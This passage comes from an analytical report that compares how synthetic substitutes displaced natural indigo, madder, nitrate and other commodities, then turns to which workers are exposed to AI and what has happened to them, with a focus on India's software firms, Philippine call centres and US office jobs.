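| Diamonds | 1954 (grit), 1970 (gems) | 2010s | about a decade for US engagement rings; unclear worldwide | Debswana down 27% in 2024, recovering in 2026 | Botswana; Surat | treasury, mine owners, polishers | production cuts; larger state stake in De Beers |

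### Long waits and short falls

Haarmann was manufacturing vanillin within about a year of its first synthesis, whereas jewellers waited more than half a century for affordable colourless synthetic diamonds. The length of the wait does not reliably predict how quickly the natural product then loses its market. Indigo planters had 19 years' notice and then lost half their market in about five. With a cheap starting material, BASF's dye could compete for the whole cotton trade at once. Nitrate producers had only four years' notice, but their share took up to 12 years to fall below half.

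The launch dates are also debatable, because each is for the version that succeeded, which people could identify only afterwards. BASF sold a half-finished indigo product in 1880. If we count from then, natural indigo took 22 years to lose half its market. Planters who had seen that product fail had some reason to expect the next one to fail too.

For people who make their living from the natural good, output matters more than market share, and output can fall much later and faster. Chile's falling market share was a warning sign at least four years before its exports collapsed after 1929.

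### Madder and colonial rule

Bihar's indigo growers were colonial subjects, and the British government refused them a tariff. If that explains why indigo growing declined so quickly, a crop grown in a self-governing country should have lasted longer. Madder is a useful test because its main growers were French by the time a synthetic replaced it, and French men had had the vote since 1848.

In a talk summarised in Scientific American's *The Alizarine Industry* in 1883, the Manchester dye manufacturer Ivan Levinstein put the former yearly madder crop at 70,000 tons of root, worth £3.15 million. Britain alone had used 23,000 tons. The Dutch had long dominated the trade, but they kept to craft methods while the French built factories, and France overtook them in the middle of the century. In one part of the Vaucluse, the district around Avignon, 50 water mills ground madder root day and night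 for eight months of the year. The crop brought the district three-quarters of a century of prosperity, according to Peeters (1975) in *Les plantes tinctoriales dans l'économie du Vaucluse au XIXe siècle*.

In 1868 chemists showed that the dye alizarin derives from anthracene, a substance in coal tar. In June 1869 the English chemist William Perkin and BASF filed patents for the same process one day apart. According to the Open University's *The birth of (synthetic) dyeing* (2019), Perkin's firm was soon making more than 400 tonnes a year and charging less than half the price of the natural dye, and the natural industry died almost overnight.

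Other accounts describe a slower decline but differ on how long it took. Dunikowska and Turko (2011), in *Fritz Haber, the damned scientist*, write that southern France still supplied more than half of the world's madder in 1881 and sold none five years later. They say the synthetic dye cost a tenth as much as the natural one. Levinstein, however, told his audience in 1883 that nobody grew madder for dye any more. Both accounts are probably too sweeping. Airiau (2019), in *Les colorants textiles*, describes research on war ministry documents and the accounts of cloth makers. It found that the makers of French army cloth used madder alongside synthetic alizarin from the 1880s, and that natural madder disappeared completely only in the early twentieth century.

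Southern growers reportedly harvested about 25,000 tonnes of madder in 1881. If this was more than half of the world's crop, the whole crop was below about 50,000 tonnes, more than a quarter less than Levinstein's earlier figure. Madder had therefore declined considerably within about ten years of synthetic alizarin's launch, and it lost most of its market within about 15. Synthetic alizarin may not have caused all of that loss, since Peeters dates the first of the crises that threatened the Vaucluse's madder trade to around 1860.

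The French state was also a customer. The army had worn madder-red trousers since 1829, and two-thirds of its soldiers still had them just before the First World War, according to the Musée de la Grande Guerre (2026). By the early twentieth century, cloth makers dyed the trousers with synthetic alizarin alone, so they no longer served their reputed purpose of supporting French growers. The museum attributes the army's attachment to red partly to the finance ministry.

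Growers' votes and a large army order therefore did not save madder. A tariff could have protected the growers in France, but they had also exported more than £1.2 million of madder in 1868, and French law did not bind dyers abroad. This single case shows that a dye crop could collapse quickly without colonial rule, though not that colonial rule made no difference to indigo. Colonial rule better explains who paid in Bihar, where the law let planters charge their tenants for release from growing a crop in decline.

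### Whether natural dyes lost on cost

In *Coloring Markets*, Engel uses British and German data on prices and trade to dispute the usual account of both dyes, that science made the synthetic much cheaper and the natural dye soon disappeared. He finds that dye markets had long been split between premium dyes and cheap bulk dyes for ordinary people's cloth. The early synthetics competed with the premium dyes. They did not enter the mass market until the 1880s, and even then they had no significant cost advantage over the natural bulk dyes. Engel concludes that synthetics took longer to displace natural dyes than historians have assumed, and that their makers won mainly by outmanoeuvring traditional growers and merchants in a new kind of industrial market.

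Engel's later dates fit the French army's slow change. His claim about cost is harder to reconcile with alizarin, whether the synthetic sold at half the price of madder or cost a tenth as much. But he is describing dyes in general, and alizarin could be an exception.

Indigo partly supports Engel's argument. In 1907 the natural dye cost only about 27 percent more than the synthetic, but it had already lost most of its market. Cotton printers had switched early because every cask of the German dye had the same strength. The German firms could also plan output and prices across several countries, which hundreds of separate planters could not do. In alizarin, Perkin's firm agreed to keep the British trade and leave continental Europe and the United States to BASF. Uniformity lowers *q*, the premium on the natural good, in the price ceiling *c* + *q*, so the formula can include that part of Engel's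 argument. It leaves out how firms divide up markets and win over customers.

### The argument from indigo and rubber

In 2009 two political scientists used indigo and rubber to consider how synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells to make useful molecules, might affect developing countries. They argue that a cheaper process benefits buyers and hurts existing producers, and that politics affects how much each gains or loses. A few large owners can organise against a new rival more easily than many small ones can, and a government that is the main buyer can favour either product. Growers in poor countries are at a disadvantage in both respects. The firms that gain are mostly abroad, where governments have little reason to compensate foreign farmers. The growers' own government loses tax revenue just as it needs to spend more.

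Rubber is their hopeful case, because natural rubber kept part of its market and Malaysia taxed exports to pay for research that raised yields. Natural indigo, in their account, had no advantage in quality, research on it failed against much richer German firms, and the colonial government gave farmers little help in moving to sugar cane. They conclude that research, retooling and safety nets can reduce the harm, and that governments must act faster when the natural good has no lasting advantage.

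Their claim that the loss of indigo impoverished rural India on a massive scale is too bleak. Bihar's indigo area did fall from 135,769 acres in 1894–95 to 404 acres 40 years later, but even in Champaran the crop had covered little of the farmland, and many tenants had wanted to stop growing it.

Their comparison also cannot show which factor decided why rubber survived and indigo did not. Natural rubber had three advantages over natural indigo: its synthetic substitute matched it less closely, its total market grew faster, and it received more help from the state. Any one of these could have been enough. The two political scientists chose the cases as extremes and call their conclusions tentative. To isolate one factor, a researcher needs cases that differ in that factor but are similar in the other two.

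### Closeness, growth and state support

Chile and Malaysia come nearest to such a pair. Both depended heavily on one export, and both governments intervened heavily. World rubber use doubled in the 1960s and, by a rough calculation from Chile's exports and market share, world nitrogen use doubled between 1913 and 1932–33. But Chile's sales collapsed, because most farmers would take nitrogen from any source, while rubber growers sold about 50% more, because makers of truck and aircraft tyres still needed natural rubber. The comparison is imperfect because Chile also faced the Great Depression, and its government mostly defended the price of nitrate, whereas Malaysia's cut the cost of producing rubber.

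The other cases mostly support the view that it matters how closely the synthetic matches the natural product. The natural trade collapsed in indigo and madder, where dyers could use the synthetic for almost everything, and grew in vanilla, where the synthetic supplies only one compound of many. But the argument becomes circular if a substitute is called close because it displaced the natural product. Chemistry alone does not settle which substitutes are close, because natural indigo and madder were mixtures too. The planters of Bihar insisted that the other substances in their indigo cake helped to colour the cloth. Vanilla growers have had far more success with a similar claim about their beans.

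One likely reason is that buyers can tell some substitutes from the natural product but not others. People who bought a blue shirt could not see which indigo was in it and had no reason to ask, so printers chose the dye, and they wanted one that was cheap and uniform. People who buy ice cream can taste some of the difference between natural and synthetic vanilla, and they can check the label to see which was used. Diamonds will be a further test of this explanation, because the buyer knows whether the stone in a ring is natural or synthetic but nobody else can see the difference.

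Growth in the total market helps only if the natural share stops falling. To keep output level, the market must grow by the same factor by which the share shrinks:

required growth = old share ÷ new share.

The rubber market doubled in the 1960s, when it needed to become only 1.4 times as large to offset natural rubber's falling share. The nitrogen market also doubled between 1913 and 1932–33, but it would have had to become about seven times as large to offset Chile's loss of share.

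State support explains survival least well. Indigo had publicly funded research, madder had the French army as a customer, and Chile's government first joined the nitrate producers' company and then controlled their exports, but all three commodities lost most of their trade. Indonesian rubber survived with little state help.

Six cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and wars disturbed three of them. But if we set aside diamonds as undecided, how closely buyers thought the synthetic matched the natural product is the only one of the three factors that separates the collapses from the survivals without an obvious exception.

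### What the policies achieved

Governments and producers tried five main things: supporting prices, raising productivity, guaranteeing purchases, helping people leave, and taxing the trade to reinvest the money. Almost nobody has compared similar places with and without a given policy, so most of the evidence about effects is circumstantial.

Price support is the best-measured policy, and the results are discouraging. The nitrate cartels that Carrera Galleguillos studied, Britain's rubber restrictions and Madagascar's minimum price for vanilla all encouraged extra supply and gave buyers a reason to look for a substitute. De Beers and Debswana could cut output more easily because they control so many mines, but they can't control the factories that grow diamonds.

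Productivity programmes in both Bihar and Malaysia often met their scientists' goals. The indigo and rubber industries fared differently because natural indigo still cost more than a synthetic that kept getting cheaper, while natural rubber had buyers who needed it. Labourers gained less than owners because both the Guggenheim process and better rubber trees let employers produce the same output with fewer workers.

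Guaranteed purchases lasted as long as the buyer had a use for the product. Britain's navy dropped natural indigo when it wanted cheaper uniforms, and the American government bought Chilean nitrate in wartime while building the ammonia plants that would compete with it. The French army probably gave madder growers a few more years of sales, but nobody seems to have worked out how much of the crop was used to dye its trousers.

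Helping people move away is the hardest policy to judge, though it addresses the loss most directly. Chilean companies paid for dismissed workers to leave Tarapacá in 1930, but the whole country was in a slump, whereas Malaysia's settlement schemes benefited from a fast-growing economy. Neither case shows what those who moved earned five or ten years later.

Taxing the trade can pay for the other policies if the government starts early and spends the money well, as Malaysia did with its rubber levy. Chile collected far more from nitrate relative to its budget, but the nitrate provinces gained no new industry on a comparable scale. A levy has to begin while the trade is still profitable, because once the price has collapsed it will tax growers who are already losing money.

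The clearest gain for poor people in Bihar came from the settlement of 1917, which falls outside these five groups. It limited how far landowners could pass their losses on to tenants, though it did nothing for natural indigo.

### International action on synthetics

No producer country could control factories abroad, so some governments turned to the United Nations. The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) first met in 1964. Its first secretary-general, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, argued that slow growth in world demand for raw materials made their prices fall relative to those of manufactured goods. Synthetics made the problem worse, and UNCTAD's commodity committee set up a permanent group to study them.

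UNCTAD's members went further in 1976, when they adopted the Integrated Programme for Commodities. It called for research to make natural products more competitive, and raised the possibility of matching the output of synthetics in rich countries to the supply of natural goods from poor ones. Matching output would have addressed the price ceiling directly, since fewer synthetic factories would mean a higher price for growers. But it needed the consent of countries whose firms and consumers gained from cheap synthetics, and they never accepted binding limits on production.

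The rubber agreement of 1979 came out of this programme. It allowed purchases and sales of natural rubber to steady the price, which importing countries could accept because they also benefited from steadier prices. It gave no power over synthetic rubber. The international effort produced one working scheme, for a crop that was already surviving, and it came decades too late for indigo and nitrate.

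The period when synthetic dyes were spreading also offers limited support for Prebisch's fear about prices. In *Lewis revisited*, Federico and Tena-Junguito (2016) studied the exports of 84 tropical countries and colonies and found no clear trend in the relative prices of tropical products between 1830 and 1913, though prices were lower in the 1920s and most of their measures then fell until 1938. The average can hide a disaster in a single crop, such as indigo.

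### Remembered and forgotten cases

Histories of synthetic substitutes overrepresent regional collapses because substitutes that fail are usually forgotten. Champaran is unusually well documented because Gandhi went there and his helpers recorded thousands of statements. Few people remember the synthetic blues that failed to displace indigo in the 1880s, or Escagenetics, whose vanilla never reached the market at a competitive price.

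Suppose that 40 natural goods face a synthetic rival, and that the natural trade collapses in eight cases and survives in 32. If historians write about six of the collapses and four of the survivals, their readers will see a collapse rate of 60 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent. The six cases in the table are also a selective sample. They include rubber and vanilla because these make an instructive contrast with indigo and nitrate, so the proportion of collapses among the six does not show how often collapse happens.

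General statements about substitution can have the same bias. The Union of International Associations' *Reduction in demand for primary commodities due to technological change* (2020) describes the market share of natural products as falling steadily and gives rubber as an example, but natural rubber has regained much of the share it lost. Ratledge names sisal, a fibre used for rope and twine, alongside indigo and rubber. Sisal and other natural fibres would be obvious additions to the sample, as would goods whose synthetic rivals failed.

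A fair sample would start from a list of goods chosen without regard to what later happened to them. One possible starting point is the work of Federico and Tena-Junguito, who took 40 tropical products (eight raw materials and 32 consumer goods) from a World Trade Organization list and estimated world trade in each for nine years between 1820 and 1938. For each product, a researcher could find every attempt to make a synthetic version, including those that failed, and follow the natural good for several decades after each launch.

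The list would need additions. It leaves out nitrate and diamonds because they are minerals, and madder because it grew in Europe. It also dates from 2006, so it may omit crops that had almost vanished by then, which would bias the sample towards survivors. A list drawn from trade statistics of about 1850 would avoid this for the dyes, and later lists could cover goods that became important afterwards, such as rubber.

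The sample would also need goods without a synthetic rival, because producer regions decline for many other reasons. Federico and Tena-Junguito cite one study that found long falls in the relative prices of tea and coffee, neither of which had lost its market to a synthetic. In their own data, tropical exports as a whole grew by 2.38 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, more than quadrupling. The clearest losers were former slave colonies in the Caribbean, especially before 1870, when hardly any synthetics were on sale. A researcher who looked only at regions that fell behind in those years and asked which new technology was responsible would have wrongly blamed synthetic chemistry.

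Finally, the study would have to track regions and people as well as goods. It would need each place's wages, employment and population from before the launch to at least 20 years after it, and the same figures for similar places that sold something else. Rodríguez-Morales did something close to this for manufacturing in Chile's provinces. Tracking workers would require records that still cover them after they leave, since a labourer who went home to Cochabamba in 1931 disappears from Chilean statistics whether or not he found work there.

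## Where AI-exposed work is concentrated and what has happened to it

Researchers have detailed estimates of *AI exposure*, meaning how much of a job's work AI could do or change. These estimates suggest which workers might lose their jobs, but they are not forecasts of job loss, and there are few records yet of workers who have lost jobs to AI. Programming and call handling score high on most recent measures. India and the Philippines sell a great deal of such work as *offshore services*, done in one country for customers in another. At the latest count, the large employers in both countries were still adding staff.

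### How researchers measure exposure

Most measures divide an occupation into tasks, score how well AI could do each one, and average the scores:

exposure of a job = sum of (weight of each task × its score).

Suppose a call-centre agent spends 50 percent of the day on standard questions, which score 0.9, 30 percent on complaints, which score 0.5, and 20 percent on calming angry customers, which scores 0.2. The job's exposure is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.64. A region's exposure is the average over its jobs, so a city with many call centres scores higher than a farming district.

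Researchers have measured exposure to AI in very different ways. Frey and Osborne asked AI experts in the 2010s to label whole occupations as automatable or not, and trained a program to extend the labels to other jobs. Webb compared the wording of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether AI could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. *AI and jobs*, a review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), compares several measures and finds that they differ even on whether low-paid or high-paid work is more exposed. The correlation between exposure and American wages is −0.56 on Frey and Osborne's measure and +0.42 on Eloundou's. Much of the difference is probably due to when the measures were made, since AI that writes text and code affects office workers more than earlier systems did.

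Most measures of AI exposure use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and their importance. Few other countries have anything as detailed, so researchers who study India or the Philippines often match local job titles to American ones. This assumes that a programmer in Hyderabad does the same tasks as one in Houston. Researchers can test that assumption with skills surveys, but these cover only 53 countries, and the surveys for developing countries date from the early 2010s.

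The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) built its 2025 index on Polish data instead. The index combines almost 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations with a survey of 1,640 workers, expert judgement and scores from AI models (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026, *Disruption without Dividend?*). It records both the average score for a job's tasks and how much the scores vary. If every task in one job scores 0.5, while half the tasks in another score 0.9 and half score 0.1, both jobs average 0.5. But the second includes work that AI can hardly do, so an employer is more likely to keep the worker for that work and give the rest to AI. The ILO puts jobs with high averages and little variation in its most exposed group.

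No exposure measure includes wages, the cost of using AI or what customers will pay for a human. A high score indicates that a substitute may exist, but not its cost *c* or the quality premium *q*, which together make up the price ceiling *c* + *q*. The scores also depend on the assumption that firms will keep organising work as they do now. A company can remove a call-centre agent's job without automating any of the agent's tasks, for example by redesigning its website so that customers stop calling.

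### Rich and poor countries

One in four jobs worldwide is in an occupation exposed to AI, according to the ILO's 2025 index (Global Issues, *AI threatens one in four jobs*, 2025). The share is 34 percent in high-income countries, 25 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 20 percent in lower-middle-income countries, including India, and 11 percent in low-income countries. IMF economists gave higher figures in 2024, about 60 percent for advanced economies and 26 percent for low-income ones, because they defined exposure differently. Both sets of estimates show more exposure in richer countries, and that ranking is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

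Gmyrek and colleagues found a similar gap in household and labour surveys, with about 32 percent of jobs exposed in rich countries and 15 percent in poor ones. Most of the gap comes from jobs that AI might automate, such as clerical work. Jobs in which AI might help the worker are spread more evenly. But in poor countries, many of the workers AI might help lack a good internet connection, while the clerks it might replace usually have one. Poor countries may therefore lose jobs to AI before they gain much from it.

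The same study found that standard measures overstate exposure in developing countries, because workers there do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich countries. This correction probably applies much less to export workers. A programmer in Bengaluru who maintains software for an American bank does work the bank could otherwise give to an American programmer. National averages mostly reflect farmers, shopkeepers and builders, so they are a poor guide to how exposed Bengaluru or Manila is.

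### What AI can do in programming and customer service

AI can now do much of the programming that Indian firms sell. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public AI models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. AI customer service systems can hold a conversation by text or voice, look up an account and settle a routine request without a human agent.

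A much-cited study found that support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour and that the least experienced gained most, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the Philippine economist JC Punongbayan. The study measured an earlier stage of AI use, in which the assistant suggested replies to a human agent, so the result is a poor guide to systems that deal with customers without one.

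The difference matters for employment because

jobs = volume of work ÷ output per worker.

If each agent handles 15 percent more calls, a call centre needs 15 percent more calls to keep all its staff. If AI handles 40 percent of calls without an agent, the volume has to grow by 67 percent (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67) to leave the same number for people. The same arithmetic applied to natural rubber's falling market share.

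Most employers have not reorganised their work this far. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) reviewed experiments, company data and surveys from seven countries. It found that large-scale job displacement remained limited and that workers reported saving only a few percent of their hours.

Online freelance work is the clearest exception. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent on freelance platforms. Clients there buy one piece of work at a time, so they can switch to AI on the next order, much as a cotton printer could switch to synthetic indigo with the next cask. A bank with a five-year outsourcing contract and thousands of undocumented procedures can't switch so quickly.

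### India's software services

India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025 and exported about $224 billion of services, according to its association, Nasscom. The industry accounted for more than a quarter of India's exports of goods and services, but only about 1 percent of its jobs. The work is concentrated in a few cities. Karnataka, the state whose capital is Bengaluru, claims about two-fifths of the country's software exports. Telangana counted just over 900,000 technology workers in 2022–23, most of them around Hyderabad. Pune, in Maharashtra, is another large centre.

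India's five largest IT firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The improvement looks larger than it otherwise would because the largest firm, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), had laid off nearly 20,000 people the year before. The five firms employ well over a million people, so their staff grew by less than 2 percent. One analyst expected the full year's increase to be among the smallest in a decade.

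Revenue is growing slowly too. In July–September 2026 it rose by 2.3 percent over the previous quarter at HCLTech, 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Infosys cut its growth forecast to 1–2 percent for the year ending March 2027, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026). Analysts expect demand to recover only in the following financial year, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026).

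AI is only one cause of this weakness. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) also lists economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension. The slump began before AI could do much programming. TCS, Infosys and Wipro together cut about 64,000 jobs in the year to March 2024, after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Separately, American visa policy has made it harder to send Indian staff to clients in the United States, so firms have hired more subcontractors there, which raises their costs but does not reduce the amount of work.

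The pattern across jobs fits AI better than these other explanations. The head of the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that firms were laying off more people than they replaced in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, mainly people with five to 12 years' experience. Hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16 percent a year, while hiring across the industry had fallen by 3 percent. Weak demand alone would probably have hurt specialists too. Clients may also have shifted budgets to new projects for reasons unrelated to AI, so the pattern is evidence that AI had some effect, but doesn't show how large it was.

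Entry-level hiring has been mixed. Infosys hired 8,000 new graduates in six months and planned to hire 20,000 for the year, and TCS expected to hire 25,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000, compared with 7,500 in the whole previous year, though it planned to catch up.

The firms argue that AI also brings them work, because clients need help to install it and connect it to old systems. Infosys earned 10.5 percent of its revenue from AI in July–September, up from 8.2 percent a quarter earlier, according to Gandharv's *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (2026). TCS put its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year. Demand from banks and insurers also helped, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

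Infosys's own figures show how much of this growth was new. Set its revenue in April–June at 100:

| Infosys revenue (April–June = 100) | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| Everything else | 91.8 | 90.6 |
| Total | 100.0 | 101.2 |

AI revenue rose by 2.4, but all other revenue fell by 1.2, so half of the gain only offset losses elsewhere. Some of the AI revenue may also be relabelled old work, since each firm decides what counts as AI revenue. The industry is right that AI has created demand, but one quarter at one company can't show whether the new work will outgrow the old or need as many people.

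Lower prices have not yet cost the owners much. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS kept an operating margin of 24 percent and Infosys one of 21 percent, and partly credits productivity gains from AI. If a client pays 10 percent less and the firm keeps the same margin, its costs must also fall by 10 percent, and most of those costs are wages. So far, clients have gained, owners are roughly where they were, and mid-career staff in routine roles have borne much of the loss. The firms report headcount for the whole company, so a decline in one city could go unnoticed, as Taltal's did in Chile's national nitrate figures.

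### The Philippines' call centres and back offices

The Philippine industry is smaller but more important to its country's economy. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Those figures equal about 4 percent of the country's jobs and roughly a third of its exports of goods and services. Most of the jobs are in Metro Manila, and Cebu is the largest centre outside it. Nearly nine in ten of the industry's workers are in contact centres and related business services.

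Philippine contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million. Their association says that AI is helping to create new services and types of job (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). The association represents the employers, and the growth in total employment does not show that AI caused it, since the centres might have hired more people without AI. Foreign investment has also continued. The Canadian firm NQX plans to spend 632 million pesos and create 725 jobs outside Metro Manila (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *Canadian BPO firm plans P632-M expansion in PH, eyes new provincial sites*).

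But revenue is rising while job growth slows, a pattern that Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026) called growth without jobs. IBPAP, the wider industry's association, once aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. Its best case is now 2.14 million, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026), and its slower scenario has employment falling slightly.

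| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, faster growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, slower growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that both scenarios assume almost the same rise in revenue per job, about 10 percent in three years. They differ in how much foreign clients will buy. Revenue would have to grow by about 10 percent by 2028 to keep employment level. If AI raised revenue per job by 30 percent, even the faster scenario's sales would support only about 1.8 million jobs, fewer than in 2025. The forecast therefore depends on AI raising productivity only modestly, even though its abilities are improving quickly.

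The cut in the target is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the old target was probably unrealistic with or without AI. Punongbayan calculates that reaching the old target of 2.5 million jobs would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, while the industry grew by 3.7 percent in 2025. The new best case requires about 4 percent a year.

American politics could also reduce hiring. The proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission would discourage firms from moving call center work abroad, and clients may postpone expansion before any rule takes effect. In the employment figures, this would look much like AI displacement. Comparing clients by country could help distinguish the two, since American rules should affect orders from American firms, while AI is also available to Australian and British firms.

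### Cities in rich countries

In the United States, the most exposed cities are among the richest. Muro, Methkupally and Kinder (2025), in *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ from those of previous technologies*, used exposure scores based on American tasks and local job counts. They estimated that AI could change at least half the tasks of 43 percent of workers in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. San Francisco, New York and Washington also ranked near the top. European research cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise finds that workers in cities, and people who mostly work from home, are more exposed.

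AI exposure varies much less between cities than production did between districts in the commodity cases. San Jose's share of AI-exposed work is only 1.4 times that of Las Vegas, because every city has offices, shops and hospitals. Champaran and Tarapacá sold goods that most other districts did not produce. San Jose's exposed workers also hold a variety of jobs at different employers, and many have savings and skills that other firms want.

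A smaller place can be in a weaker position than a larger one with the same exposure to AI. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre, Muro and colleagues (2026) combined exposure with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job prospects. They counted 6.1 million Americans with high exposure and little capacity to adapt. About 86 percent of these workers were women, and many were clerks and administrative staff. They held the highest share of local jobs in smaller places such as university towns and state capitals, where a few large institutions employ many office workers. In the terms used for the commodity cases, their skills are more specific to their present jobs and they have fewer other employers to turn to.

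It is unclear whether exposed cities have already done worse, because the main studies of outcomes compare occupations, not places. According to The Straits Times, in June 2026 researchers at Yale found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment. In August, researchers at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, largely because firms hired fewer of them. In an earlier version of the study, the gap was about 13 percent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that researchers found effects smaller than 1 percent in Denmark.

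The national findings can all be true at once. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labour force, so a sharp fall in their hiring may barely change total employment. Such an effect would also be hard to detect by comparing cities. If AI had reduced exposed jobs by 4.5 percent everywhere, San Jose would have lost 1.9 percent of its jobs and Las Vegas 1.4 percent. That half-point difference would be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in tourism, house prices and technology investment.

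### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report gives the largest estimate of a shortfall in American office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the findings of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The two groups projected the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward to the present. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million.

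White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the decline came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They named AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. Lowering the assumed growth in white-collar jobs after 2019 by 0.2 percentage points a year would reduce the estimate of missing jobs by nearly half a million. AI is also unlikely to be the only cause, because employment began to fall about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies used AI for much of their office work and interest rates had been rising steeply for a year.

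The report's evidence on entry-level workers is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This fall is modest, since a 5 percent drop from 20 entry-level postings in every 100 would leave 19. The subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's website refers to AI "narrowing the first rung of office careers", which is a stronger causal claim than the researchers' caution supports.

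By contrast, in a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and recruiters, 46 percent of employers that had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 percent said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These percentages count employers rather than jobs, so total entry-level hiring could still have fallen. If 46 firms each hire one more graduate and 13 firms each hire ten fewer, 84 fewer graduates are hired overall. Payroll records, such as those the Stanford researchers used, avoid this problem.

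The figure for missing jobs is also a national total, so it does not show where those jobs would have been. San Jose and New York could probably absorb much of the loss if most of it fell there, but the same loss would do more harm in state capitals with few other office employers. Employment data by county and occupation could help to locate the missing jobs, but people who were never hired do not appear in layoff lists, and some will have moved elsewhere to look for work.

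### Policy in exposed regions

Governments and non-profits have so far mostly adopted training. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded RAISE US, which began in June 2026 with more than $500 million, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). That would come to about $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing jobs. The group is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah to connect schools with employers, and is considering tax incentives to keep people in work. The programmes are too new to have results. Companies that sell AI are helping to fund the group, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

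Raimondo chose to work with states partly because she expects little from the federal government. She told a Harvard audience she had "almost no confidence" that it would address the problem, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). The think tank Equitable Growth argued in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty about the pace of change is no reason to delay help for workers. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Unlike compensation for layoffs, his proposal would help people who have not been laid off.

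India has spent mainly on developing AI. In 2024 its government approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The largest share was for computing power, and less than a tenth was for training. India's new labour code, in force since November 2025, is closer to a policy for displaced workers. An employer that retrenches a worker must pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker. The law excludes managers and many supervisors, and it provides nothing for graduates whom Wipro would have hired in an ordinary year.

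In the Philippines, the industry has led the response. IBPAP's plan for 2028 shifts the emphasis from adding staff to building skills for AI and more valuable services, such as financial analysis and healthcare administration. Punongbayan argues that public money should pay only for training that employers demonstrably need, and that officials should judge it by how many trainees find work, stay in it and earn more. He also wants firms to offer paid apprenticeships, because AI is taking over the simple tasks on which call-centre recruits used to learn. Recruits who start with complex complaints will make expensive mistakes, and once trained they may leave for a competitor that did not pay for their training, so employers are unlikely to offer enough apprenticeships without a subsidy or a shared levy.

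## How far the commodity cases inform forecasts about AI

Apprenticeships in Manila's call centres will be worthwhile only if foreign clients still want people to answer their calls in ten years. The commodity cases can help forecast that demand only to the extent that selling a service resembles selling a crop.

### The case for the analogy

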